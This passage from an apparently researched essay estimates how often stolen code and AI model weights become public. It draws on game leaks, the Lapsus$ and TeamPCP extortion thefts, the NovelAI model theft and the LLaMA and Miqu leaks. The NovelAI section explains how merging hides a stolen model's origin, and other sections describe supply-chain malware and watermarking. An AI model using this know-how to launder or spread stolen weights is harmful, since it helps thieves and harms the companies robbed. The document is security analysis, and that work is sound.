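Fans want unfinished and cancelled games for their own sake, whereas few people would want an old version of pcAnywhere. The *Half-Life 2* leak gave players an early look at a game they were impatient to play. The *Grand Theft Auto V* files revealed expansions that Rockstar had planned and dropped, and players discussed them online within a day. People were interested in the 2026 Valve archive partly because it might contain remains of *Half-Life 2: Episode Three*, a sequel that Valve never released.

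Some fans also use leaked source code to improve games. After a former developer leaked the code of the flight simulator *Falcon 4.0* in 2000, players spent years fixing faults and improving the graphics. In 2003 Willison called a comment about this the most interesting he had read on the Valve leak, but he doubted that the *Half-Life 2* code would do as much good, because Valve already supported players who modified its games. Other enthusiasts want to preserve old games whose owners have lost or thrown away the code. A public copy is more useful to all of these people than a private one, and they will keep reposting it after the owner gets a link removed.

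Publication can also bring the thief attention. In Communications of the ACM's *Autistic Teen/Elite Cybercriminal Sentenced to Life in a Secure Hospital*, the forensic psychiatrist Carole Lieberman says that Kurtaj found the attention from his hacks "intoxicating" and it pushed him to do more. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told Computer Weekly that game companies attract criminals partly because attacking them earns "kudos" from other criminals. Attention is also useful for a protest. In August 2026 a hacker calling themselves Cyberleek posted clips and an apparent map from *Grand Theft Auto VI*, an unreleased game with millions of impatient fans, to protest the way publishers sell games. Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is the hacker Cyberleek that leaked Grand Theft Auto VI gameplay* (2026) lists the demands, including an end to digital pre-orders.

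A desire for status explains less about anonymous leaks. Sixteen entries on the volunteers' list mention 4chan, where most people post without a name. Someone who posts code there gets little lasting credit, except perhaps from friends who know. Generosity, a grudge or a wish to preserve the game may explain those leaks better, but the list rarely gives a motive.

A thief who wants to sell stolen game code has few potential buyers. An established studio could not openly use a competitor's code, and it would risk a lawsuit if an employee recognised the code or the competitor found traces of it in a finished game. That leaves buyers who already work outside the law, such as the operator of the *Lineage II* servers, people who write cheats, and collectors. Tech4Gamers expected the *Grand Theft Auto V* leak to make cheating easier in the game's online version. Cheat sellers would have preferred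 to be the only ones with the code, so they had a reason to buy it early and keep it secret.

A thief with stolen game code has more reason to publish it than one with an industrial design that a competitor could use in secret, because the game code would bring in little money but attract a large audience. Game leaks are also easier to find, because fans notice a new archive within hours, identify its contents and write about them. Leaked code from an accounting program might sit on a forum for months before anyone recognised it. Games are therefore likely to be overrepresented in any collection of known leaks.

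### Counting the leaks

The volunteers' list has 186 entries for code that its owners did not officially release, and 36 of the descriptions use some form of the word "leak". That is a rough measure of thefts, because the volunteers use the word for break-ins, leaks by former employees and uploads of unknown origin. They also describe some thefts, including the one from Capcom, in other words.

Most of the remaining entries do not involve theft. Collectors bought old discs and computers, developers handed over their own archives, and in about a dozen cases the publisher shipped the source code by mistake, as when Electronic Arts put the code of *FIFA 97* on a demonstration disc.

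Fifteen entries, including *Half-Life 2* and *Grand Theft Auto V*, concern games whose code was stolen in a break-in or ransomware attack. They come from only about eleven thefts, because the Capcom and CD Projekt attacks account for three entries each. In nine of the eleven thefts, the code eventually became available to anyone. In the other two, which involved *Empire* and *Lineage II*, the code is better classified as having had limited circulation.

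Nine of the eleven listed thefts of game code, or 82 percent, ended in public release, but that share can't be applied to all thefts of game code. A game gets onto the list because its source code is available, so a theft that stayed private normally has no entry, and the total number of thefts is unknown. If there were a hundred more that only the thieves and perhaps the studios know about, the share would be 9 in 111, or about 8 percent.

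Long delays also distort the figure. A list compiled in 2015 would have left out *Heavenly Sword*, although thieves had taken its code seven years earlier.

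## Lapsus$ and TeamPCP: thefts by extortion groups

The volunteers' list of leaked games misses most thefts that stayed private. A list of everything one group is known to have stolen avoids part of this problem because it will include some code that never appeared online. Two extortion groups have left enough evidence for such a list. Lapsus$ stole source code from several large technology companies in early 2022 and published code from four of the seven victims considered here. TeamPCP took code from the French AI company Mistral AI and from GitHub in May 2026 and offered it for sale. It is still unclear who has that code.

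### What Lapsus$ took in 2022

Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, based mainly in Britain and Brazil, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The board, an American panel of government officials and security experts, found that the group, which included teenagers, relied on stolen passwords and on tricking employees rather than on new hacking techniques. Lapsus$ used a public Telegram channel to announce its thefts and leak much of what it stole. The channel had more than 40,000 followers, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022).

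A few entries in the board's list of thefts are unreliable because the list draws on press reports, companies' disclosures and the attackers' own claims, and some victims refused to take part in the review. For example, according to the list, attackers published the code of two flagship games. It cites the Rockstar hacker's forum post, but the full *Grand Theft Auto V* code came out only after the board had finished its report.

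On 26 February 2022 Lapsus$ broke into the chip designer Nvidia and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. It threatened to publish the data unless Nvidia removed a feature that limited cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. It also demanded that Nvidia make its driver software open source. When the threats failed, the group offered to sell a way around the mining limit for $1 million and a share of the proceeds. Lapsus$ said that Nvidia had connected to the computer holding the stolen data and encrypted it, but that the group had a backup.

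Lapsus$ eventually released about 150 gigabytes of the Nvidia data, including two code-signing certificates, which computers use to check that a program comes from Nvidia. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that malware was later signed with them. Criminals could therefore benefit from the leak without understanding Nvidia's source code.

By 4 March the group had posted 190 gigabytes of Samsung's data, including source code, as a torrent. On 22 March it began releasing 37 gigabytes of source code from more than 250 Microsoft projects. It had boasted about the break-in while still downloading the code, and Microsoft cut off its access. Because the group was copying the projects in alphabetical order, it got code for Azure, Bing and Cortana but not for products later in the alphabet.

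Globant, a software consultancy, acknowledged a break-in on 30 March after Lapsus$ published 70 gigabytes of its data. The intruders had used a five-year-old access token that still worked. Some of the code belonged to Globant's customers, so, as in the Mainsoft case, companies' code was stolen from a business partner.

The group also claimed to have 200 gigabytes of source code from the telephone company Vodafone, which said it was investigating. The board lists this only as a claim and mentions no release.

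Outsiders learned of two more thefts because a rival criminal gave KrebsOnSecurity a week of the group's private messages. In March 2022 the leader, a 17-year-old who called himself White, used a script to download more than 30,000 source code repositories from the telephone company T-Mobile. (A repository holds a project's code and its change history.) White had also taken many gigabytes of code from SASCAR, a Brazilian company that tracks lorries and other fleet vehicles. He taunted SASCAR's employees during the break-in, but the group did not boast online about the theft.

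The members kept stolen data on rented servers so that police searching their homes would find nothing. Then one of them reported that the FBI had seized the server with the T-Mobile code and that they had no backup. They broke into T-Mobile again to replace the lost copy, but the company's systems revoked their access. T-Mobile told KrebsOnSecurity that it had no evidence that the intruder had obtained anything of value. This is hard to reconcile with White's screenshot of the finished download, unless the company considered the code worthless.

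| Victim | Taken, by the best available account | Published | Demand reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1 TB (claimed) | About 150 GB | Remove the mining limit, open the drivers |
| Samsung | 190 GB | 190 GB | None found |
| Microsoft | 37 GB | 37 GB | None found |
| Globant | 70 GB | 70 GB | None found |
| Vodafone | 200 GB (claimed) | None known | None found |
| T-Mobile | Over 30,000 repositories | None known | None found |
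| SASCAR | Many gigabytes | None known | None found |

Some of these companies may have received demands that never became public. The board describes several without naming the victims. One telecommunications company received a text message demanding $4 million. Another company received demands with differing amounts and deadlines while the group was auctioning the company's source code.

Okta, which manages logins for other companies, is not in the table. The intruders reached Okta tools that contained source code, but the board does not list any copying of it. Mercado Libre, a Latin American online marketplace, is another reported victim, but the outcome of that theft is too poorly documented to classify.

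### The share that Lapsus$ published

Lapsus$ published at least some material from four of the seven victims in the table, or 57 percent. That percentage depends heavily on the criteria used for counting.

| Way of counting | Published | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any publication | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Complete publication only | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Any publication, leaving out Vodafone | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Any publication, adding Mercado Libre as unpublished | 4 of 8 | 50% |
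| Any publication, adding Electronic Arts and Rockstar | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Only thefts that the group announced | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| By volume, for the five victims with a figure | 447 of about 1,500 GB | 30% |

Nvidia accounts for the difference between the first two rows, since about 85 percent of the data the group claimed to have taken from the company stayed private. Publishing only part of a stolen codebase can still do a lot of damage, because each file can be useful alone. A model usually needs all its weights to work properly, so an AI company might lose little if a thief released 15 percent of them. The stricter count of 43 percent is therefore the closer comparison for stolen models.

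Nvidia also accounts for most of the total volume. Without it, the group published 297 of 497 gigabytes, or 60 percent. These totals include some data other than source code, and the Nvidia and Vodafone figures are the group's own claims.

Although Lapsus$ wanted attention, the public record was missing some of its thefts that stayed private. Four of the five thefts it announced led to publication, or 80 percent. Including the two thefts from the leaked messages, the table shows four publications from seven thefts, or 57 percent. The true share may be lower, because the messages cover just one week and the seized server had held months of stolen code. If there were five more unannounced thefts that stayed private, for example, the share would be 4 in 12, or 33 percent.

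All four releases of stolen code came within five weeks of the Nvidia break-in. By Scott Alexander's estimate, a leading AI model released that soon after its theft would still be about five months ahead of open-weight models.

Lapsus$ may have published so much because money was not its main aim. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the messages suggest that White cared little for ransoms and was obsessed with stealing and leaking source code. He once cut off the group's access to T-Mobile customer accounts, which other members wanted to use to rob wealthy people, and said he would rather focus on source code. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the group demanded payments but rarely followed up, and that researchers also suspected it of seeking notoriety, amusement and political ends.

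The group's reasons for keeping the T-Mobile and SASCAR code private are unknown. KrebsOnSecurity considered whether the members were looking for security flaws or already had buyers. The police may also have intervened before the group could publish the code. The T-Mobile theft is weak evidence that thieves choose to keep code private, because the group lost its only copy.

### TeamPCP and the Mistral theft

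TeamPCP became known in late 2025 for attacking companies through the free software that their programmers use. The group hides malware in popular tools to steal passwords and access keys from programmers who install them. Some of those programmers maintain other tools, so the hackers can use their keys to publish infected versions of those too (KrebsOnSecurity, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, 2026). A self-spreading program called Mini Shai-Hulud automates much of this process.

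In May 2026 the malware got into TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces, and then onto a Mistral developer's device. Within days somebody using the TeamPCP name was offering Mistral's code on a criminal forum. The seller claimed to have about 450 repositories, totalling 5 gigabytes, with code for training, adjusting, testing and running AI models. The asking price was a negotiable $25,000. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the seller promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to release everything for free if nobody bought it within a week. The group would delete the files if Mistral paid, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026).

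Mistral confirmed part of this. Its spokesperson said that intruders had temporarily compromised a code-management system on 12 May, but had reached only non-critical repositories and no customer data, hosted services or research environments. According to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*, the spokesperson also said that the attackers had sent an extract from one repository, with code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing. The extract suggests that they had some internal code, but does not establish that they had 450 repositories or that any of them contained the more valuable code for training models.

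Mistral AI's own security notice, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), warns customers about infected versions of its software packages and mentions the developer's device. It reports no impact on the company's infrastructure and does not mention stolen repositories. Mistral closed the investigation on 14 May, two days after publishing the notice.

Neither side described the stolen files as model weights. At two bytes per parameter, 5 gigabytes could hold a model of only 2.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. A free release would have shown outsiders how Mistral builds and runs its models, but would probably not have given them a model worth having.

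There is no good evidence that TeamPCP sold the code or carried out its threat to publish it. The code seemed to reappear in September. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, reported that a post titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" went up on a criminal forum on the 17th and that Mistral denied any new intrusion. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, found that at least four of the repository names matched those in the May offer, but could not tell whether the seller had the stolen files or was running a scam.

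The matching names are weak evidence that the seller had the code, because Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* had printed 24 of them in May, and anyone could have copied a few into a fake advertisement. An offer to sell the code also does not rule out a free copy elsewhere, since William Genovese found buyers for Windows code that other people were giving away. As of December 2026, the theft belongs under "unknown". If the September seller did have the code, it was in limited circulation four months after the theft.

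### TeamPCP's other thefts

TeamPCP took code from at least two other companies. On 19 May GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, said it was investigating unauthorised access to its internal repositories. TeamPCP had listed GitHub's source code for sale on a criminal forum, according to The Hacker News (2026). Hackread reported that the group claimed to have at least 3,800 repositories and wanted $95,000 for them. The intruders got in after a GitHub developer installed an infected add-on for a code editor. CPO Magazine identifies the add-on as Nx Console, which had more than two million installations. No sale or free release of the GitHub code has been confirmed.

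Data stolen from Checkmarx, which makes software that checks code for security flaws, did become public. According to trackr.live, a little-known security blog, someone using the Lapsus$ name published about 96 gigabytes of it on 26 April 2026, on both the dark web and the ordinary internet. In the blog's view, TeamPCP stole the data and handed it over to the publishers. They may have had little to do with the Lapsus$ of 2022, which the Cyber Safety Review Board believed had stopped operating under that name by 2023. The blog also reports that 92 gigabytes of compressed European Commission data, including emails, went on sale through the marketplace of ShinyHunters, the group that later threatened Rockstar.

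On the available evidence, OpenAI was not a victim of code theft. The TanStack malware infected two employees' devices, which had access to a limited set of the company's internal repositories. CNews reports that the attackers obtained some access credentials, but there was no sign that anyone had used them in further attacks.

| Victim | Taken | Asking price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmarx | About 96 GB of company data | Not reported | Published in April 2026 by someone using the Lapsus$ name |
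| Mistral AI | About 450 repositories, 5 GB (claimed) | $25,000 | Unknown, possible resale in September 2026 |
| GitHub | At least 3,800 repositories (claimed) | $95,000 | Unknown |

Code from one of the three thefts was published, a rate of 33 percent, but this rate is much less reliable than the Lapsus$ rate. Two of the three thefts were only about seven months old in December 2026, so the code could still come out. The source for the one publication is also obscure.

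The list of victims is probably incomplete too. Australian police arrested two alleged TeamPCP members on 26 August. Police estimated that the campaign had hit more than 1,000 organisations and taken over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). Most of these organisations may have lost only credentials, but a programmer's credentials often give access to code. Police were still examining a large amount of seized data after the arrests, and may find thefts that nobody has announced.

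The arrests are unlikely to have recovered every copy. A Google analyst told KrebsOnSecurity that TeamPCP was a community of individually skilled hackers rather than a structured crew. One of its close associates is a broker who sells stolen data on criminal forums. If the September seller had Mistral's code, at least one copy remained outside police custody. In the T-Mobile case, by contrast, the FBI apparently seized the only copy.

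Automated attacks can also publish a company's code without the attacker looking at it, wanting it, or making a separate decision about that company. In September 2025 an earlier program called Shai-Hulud infected more than 180 software packages, copied passwords and keys into public repositories, and made some victims' private repositories public. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido wrote that there was no sign TeamPCP was involved and that the group had only cloned the program later, although news reports often blamed it for the original attack.

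### What a ransom buys

To make money over many thefts, an extortion group needs to publish often enough after a refusal, and withhold the stolen material often enough after a payment, that paying makes a noticeable difference. Its threats would soon stop working if it never published anything, and victims would have no reason to pay if it published everything regardless.

Suppose that a company expects to lose $1 million if its code becomes public. It believes that the thieves will publish with a probability of 80 percent if it refuses to pay and 30 percent if it pays. Payment then lowers the expected loss from $800,000 to $300,000, so the company should pay at most $500,000, even if it has no moral or legal objection. If it thinks the thieves are equally likely to publish either way, it should pay nothing. (All these figures are invented.)

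The company can't check whether the thieves have kept their promise to delete what they stole, because even if they delete one copy in front of it, they may have another. After police seized the systems of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency reported that some of the data on them belonged to victims who had paid. LockBit had therefore kept some data after payment, but the finding doesn't show how often this happened or whether LockBit ever published or sold any of that data.

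A promise is even less reliable when several people may have copies, as with TeamPCP. The member who takes the money might keep their word while another sells the files. The promise to sell to only one buyer has the same weakness. A buyer who paid $25,000 for Mistral's code in May would have had reason to feel cheated by the September offer, if it was genuine.

Lapsus$ had little to lose by breaking a promise, because it operated under that name for only a few months and its members could have started again under another. An established group has a reputation to protect, so it has more reason to keep a paying victim's data private. LockBit's example suggests that such a group may still retain the data instead of deleting it.

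Stolen model weights would give an extortionist more leverage than most source code, because the owner can do less to limit the harm from publication. But the company mainly needs the weights to stay secret while its model is ahead of its competitors. If it paid a ransom and the thief waited six months before publishing, the company would still have received most of what it paid for. An extortion case involving weights could therefore end in public release, but too late to give the public a leading model. The exception is weights that are dangerous in themselves, because publishing them would matter even after other models had overtaken them.

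### The victims who pay

Nobody knows how many of Lapsus$'s victims paid. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no evidence of ransom payments to the group and was not aware of the group selling stolen data. It did not rule out that some victims had paid without telling the police. Other experts told the board that they had seen some victims pay. Both accounts can be true, because a company that pays to keep a theft secret has a reason not to report it.

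Secret payments would make the publication rate calculated from known victims too high, because outsiders may never learn of a theft if the company pays and the group keeps its word. If the company refuses, the group may post the code on Telegram, which makes the theft public and adds it to the count.

The same problem affects counts from leak sites, the websites where extortion groups name their victims and post or auction stolen data. Karakurt, a group that the board studied alongside Lapsus$, ran one for auctions. If a group names only victims that refuse to pay, its site omits those that paid. Suppose the group robs 100 companies and 30 pay. It names the other 70 and publishes data from 60 of them. Counting only the named victims gives a publication rate of 86 percent, but the real rate is 60 percent.

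Leak sites can also lead to overcounts. A group may name a victim before negotiations have finished and remove the name once the company pays. It may exaggerate what it took, or name a company from which it took nothing. Estimating how often stolen code becomes public also requires checking what the group posted, because an archive may contain customer records or employees' emails but no source code.

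## The NovelAI image models, 2022

In October 2022 someone stole the image-generating models of a service called NovelAI and gave them away. As in the Mistral theft, an outsider copied an AI company's private code, but the NovelAI files also included complete, working models.

### The break-in and the torrents

NovelAI, a subscription service run by the American company Anlatan, generates stories and pictures. Its image generator opened on 3 October 2022. Customers typed in keywords and got back pictures in the style of Japanese animation. Anlatan made the model by taking Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download, and training it further on pictures from Danbooru, a site where fans repost anime art, often without the artists' permission.

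The breach happened on 6 October, three days after the launch. According to a Chinese community guide to NovelAI's models, the company said that some of its software and source code had leaked. Analytics India Magazine reported that a 4chan user had taken the model with an exploit on GitHub, where Anlatan kept its code. An anonymous Hugging Face user also blamed unauthorised access to the company's GitHub and a "secondary repository" (stopleakedmodel, 2023, *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出*). The leaked files included private GitHub repositories, which is consistent with these accounts, but nobody has publicly explained the exploit.

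The thief distributed the files as a torrent with a short readme, which Genius-Society's *简介 NovelAI Mirror* reproduces. The torrent held several models, including the one "NovelAI uses in production", the code for training and running them, and Anlatan's GitHub repositories. The thief had removed passwords and keys from the code, which spared Anlatan some further break-ins, and signed the files so that people could recognise altered copies. The readme made no demands for money or anything else, but it asked downloaders to keep sharing the torrent so that the files would stay available.

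The leaker had not managed to run the models in the free programs that hobbyists used for Stable Diffusion, and told readers to work it out for themselves, which they did within days. By 10 October, according to the Chinese guide, people had the most popular of these programs running on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. On 11 October, at most eight days after the product went on sale, the guide noted a new setting that let people make pictures at home for free that were close to those from NovelAI's own website. A second torrent, according to the hobbyists' guide *sdg FAQ*, packaged some of the models with a program for running them, which saved newcomers most of the work.

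A developer known as AUTOMATIC1111 wrote that popular program. NovelAI's leaked files included hypernetworks, small add-on networks that change a model's style. After the leak, AUTOMATIC1111 added support for hypernetworks, and NovelAI's team accused him of using its stolen code. He replied that he had written the code himself from older published research, and that NovelAI had used some of his code. The administrators of Stable Diffusion's Discord server banned him. Drennan, in *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, records that users asked the head of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, to explain both the ban and NovelAI's use of the developer's code. Copies of the program that people already had kept the feature after the ban.

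Anlatan also tried to get the files taken down. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices*, a public list kept by the model-sharing site, includes one from NovelAI dated 22 November 2022. On 30 November Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the leaked models and contained some of the company's server code, along with 23 copies that other users had made. Anlatan had caught the same user once before. Google apparently received earlier notices, dated 12 November, about notebooks (ready-made scripts that run on Google's computers) that distributed the models. The text of these notices comes from *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a Hugging Face discussion. Other users called its author a spammer, but the author gives reference numbers for the notices.

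All of these notices came more than five weeks after the breach. Some download links had stopped working by 19 October, but the Chinese guide then included a request for readers with spare space to set up replacements. Such notices also could not stop the torrent.

### Merging

Hobbyists soon began to merge the leaked models with others of the same design. A program averages each weight in one model with the corresponding weight in the other, often giving one model more influence. The new model mixes the styles of both, and making it takes minutes on a home computer and requires no training.

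For example, if a certain weight is 0.8 in the leaked model and 0.2 in another, it is 0.5 in an equal merge. The new file has a different name and usually different numbers from either parent. If somebody then merges the result equally with a third model, and somebody else merges that equally with a fourth, the leaked model contributes an eighth of the final average, provided the other models don't contain it too. A programmer who suspects theft of source code can look for copied lines, but a merged model may not contain a single number that matches the original, so a website can't identify it by checking uploads against a list of known stolen files.

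NovelAI, or anyone else who has the original weights, can measure how closely a suspect model resembles them overall. A merge that is half NovelAI should still resemble them strongly. Detection gets harder as NovelAI's share falls, and a resemblance doesn't show whether the person who made the merge knew it contained NovelAI's weights.

Merging works well for models trained from the same base model, because their weights still correspond to one another. Like NovelAI's models, most hobbyists' anime models were versions of Stable Diffusion with extra training, so the leaked files could be merged with many of them.

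### How much later models owed to the leak

Some model makers published their recipes. *aichan pick*, a collection of models from a Korean forum and elsewhere, gives the recipe for one called Treebark, which begins with a popular anime model, Anything V3. The maker subtracted the weights of NovelAI's "animesfw" model (presumably "safe for work") from those of its "animefull" model, and added a fifth of the difference to Anything V3. NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* says the company's full model had a larger training set than its curated one and coped better with "cruder concepts", so the maker was probably trying to add some of that ability. The maker then subtracted "animefull" from another model, which would leave only what somebody else's training had added to it. Two more merges followed. Someone who downloaded Treebark without reading the recipe would have had no reason to connect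 it with NovelAI.

Other makers lost track of which models they had merged into their own. In *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user who wanted to avoid the stolen weights asked the creator of a model whether it contained them. The creator said that the leaked model was not the base but might have come in through a merge, and could not confirm this because "I forgot which models I merged it with". The creator promised to use untainted models next time, but did not want to remake the current one because of the expense.

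Hobbyists have claimed that most anime-style models of that generation were based on the leak. This is plausible, because the leaked model was good and people could easily merge it with others, but the claim rests on community testimony. The recipes are also testimony, but they are more specific, and makers have little reason to falsely claim they used stolen files. None of these sources includes a count of the models or a comparison of their weights, so they support the conclusion that the leak influenced many later models, but not an estimate of the percentage.

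Anything V3 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model contains the leaked weights. The Hugging Face discussion with the notices to Google includes claims that it does and that its publisher admitted copyright infringement. But the notices don't mention Anything V3, and other users dismissed the evidence. By 2026 somebody had packaged a later model, Anything V5, for Android phones in a file of about 1.2 gigabytes. Its page, *Anything V5 (MNN)*, traces its origin only to the model-sharing site Civitai, and the model may or may not contain some of NovelAI's work.

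The leak probably influenced only one generation of models directly. Ordinary merging requires two models with the same arrangement of weights, and hobbyists have since moved to newer designs. CircleStone Labs and Comfy Org trained Anima, a recent anime model with 2 billion parameters, on several million anime pictures. They say they used no synthetic data, which would rule out deliberately training it on pictures from the leaked model.

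### NovelAI after the leak

NovelAI stayed in business after the theft. In March 2023 Anlatan was one of the first customers for a new generation of Nvidia's data-centre processors. It used them to train a much better image model, NovelAI Diffusion V3, which it released on 15 November 2023, thirteen months after the leak. At least some enthusiasts thought the paid service was well ahead again. A fan-written guide to V3 has entries on why it was so much better than anything people could run at home and whether home models would ever catch up.

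NovelAI later released the weights of the stolen model, the full version of its first anime model, for research and personal use. By then it had dropped the model from its service. It has also released the weights of its second version. People who want the first model no longer need the torrent, and a merge that contains it may now have a lawful origin.

Anlatan may have lost subscribers who made pictures at home instead of paying for them, but there seem to be no public figures for this. The company also sold story-writing and the convenience of not needing a graphics card, and the leak didn't take away either. Its recovery is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a company whose main product leaked.

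### Why the models became public, and whether a frontier model would

The NovelAI models were small. LibreSD's *NovelAI* lists files of 2.13 to 7.7 gigabytes, the largest of which takes about ten minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. Anyone with a modest gaming computer could run the models, which gave thousands of people a reason to keep sharing them by torrent.

Few hobbyists could run a stolen frontier language model. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, but the largest version of Llama 3.1 is about a hundred times the size of the biggest NovelAI file. Even after compression, it needs about fifty times the memory of the card in the Chinese guide. Files of that size can still spread, as the Electronic Arts and Valve archives did. Hobbyists could use a smaller stolen model, but it would have to compete with free models of a similar size.

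In October 2022, Stable Diffusion was already public, and its users had programs that needed only small changes to run NovelAI's model. The thief had also taken NovelAI's code, so anyone who got stuck could look up how the company ran the model.

In 2026, many people run open-weight language models, and firms such as Fireworks AI do so commercially, so expertise in running them is widespread. But a closed model might have an unfamiliar design, and if a thief took only the weights, others would have to reconstruct the program that runs them. That could take skilled people much longer than the few days NovelAI's model took, which matters if the model will be ahead for only six months.

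Merging would also be less useful at first, because a closed model trained from scratch has no related public models to merge with. People could train altered versions of it and merge those with each other, but every version would derive from the stolen model, so its identity would be much harder to obscure. The exception is a closed model built on an open-weight one, as Anlatan's was.

No one is known to have asked Anlatan for a ransom. Someone may have made a private demand, but if the breach happened on 6 October, there was little time to negotiate before the files became public. The thieves who took Mistral's code, by contrast, wanted a buyer, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). The NovelAI leaker's motive is unknown. Genius-Society attributes the theft to NovelAI's high prices for a product based on a free model, and the readme's motto,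 "One for all, and all for one", would fit that explanation.

Some people would surely resent a frontier company for similar reasons, including its use of other people's work as training data. But its weights would be worth far more to a competitor or government than an anime model's were, so a thief would lose much more by giving them away. A waiting audience is the only condition from the NovelAI case that clearly holds for a frontier model.

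## LLaMA, Miqu and Claude Code: copies that got out without a break-in

In three other AI leaks, material became public after the companies themselves had given it to outsiders, whereas the NovelAI thief had to get into a company's private files. Meta sent the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023, Mistral shared an early model with selected customers, and Anthropic shipped the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, by mistake in 2026.

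### LLaMA, February and March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta began letting researchers at universities, companies, government bodies and charities apply for the weights of its LLaMA models. Meta considered each request separately, and successful applicants agreed to a licence that barred commercial use. The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article about the leak, LLaMA beat OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison.

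A 4chan user called "llamanon" then posted a torrent containing the smallest and largest models, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). *Runaway LLaMA* says the torrent contained the entire family. Tech Newsday dates the post to a Thursday. This must have been 2 March, because that was the only Thursday between Meta's offer and the press reports of 8 March. The weights became public six days after researchers could first request them. Somebody proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

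Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended its way of releasing models (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also said it would not stop its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023). Meta sent takedown requests when people uploaded the weights to GitHub and Hugging Face, but, as with NovelAI, these could not stop the torrent. Hugging Face's chief executive also warned users not to post the weights.

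People soon got LLaMA running on ordinary hardware. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter model, which takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the same model into a chatbot, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, so some of what people did with LLaMA would have been possible without the leak.

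Researchers at Stanford trained a version of LLaMA, called Alpaca, to follow instructions, but withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* describes this as ironic, because conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked files.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised the release in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Mark Zuckerberg, dated 6 June. They said Meta should have foreseen the leak. They feared fraud, malware and harassment, but the misuse they could point to after three months was mild, such as people using LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. The senators also accepted that researchers can do things with a full model that they can't easily do with a closed one.

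It is unclear who llamanon was or how they got the weights. If an approved researcher passed the weights on, that person misused access Meta had granted, which counts as theft here. But Meta had chosen to send the weights to many outsiders, so the case is poor evidence about models that a company tries to keep on its own computers.

The leak did not make Meta more secretive, and the company published the weights of later models, including *Llama 3.1-405B*, which Epoch AI lists under July 2024. It was April 2026 before Meta announced Muse Spark, which CAIS's *AISN #71* describes as a closed model approaching the frontier.

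### Miqu, January 2024

A Mistral model leaked through one of the company's customers. In January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded it to Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b, and an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

Users had to guess where Miqu came from. In most of their tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model at the time, and in one benchmark it came behind only GPT-4. The name could also be short for "Mistral quantized". VentureBeat reported that some people suspected Mistral of leaking the model itself, because the company often released models with little publicity. None of this proved who had made Miqu.

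Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made that model by further training Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could start working with a few customers quickly.

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantizing to 4 bits rounds each weight to the nearest available value. If those values are 0.1 apart, 0.18 and 0.23 both become 0.2. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, plus a little for the scale factor stored with each group of weights.

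The leaked weights had been rounded, so the leak didn't include the full-precision originals. Users in *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, said people had converted Miqu back to 16 bits, but one pointed out that the original weights were better. Converting a rounded value of 0.2 back to 16 bits doesn't reveal whether it was once 0.18 or 0.23. Several users begged Mistral for the original. The rounded copy was still useful, and one user reported running it on a server rented for $30 a month.

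A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a copy. A developer might make tiny changes to certain weights, or train the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can tell which customer's copy leaked. Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it led the company to the employee. A watermark may deter a customer who knows about it from leaking the model, but it cannot prevent copying.

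Mistral let the model stay on Hugging Face, where Mensch's only request was a joking suggestion that the uploader "might consider attribution". He could be relaxed because Mistral had made better models since. But the old model the public got still equalled or beat Mistral's best free one in most tests.

### Leaks shortly before a planned release

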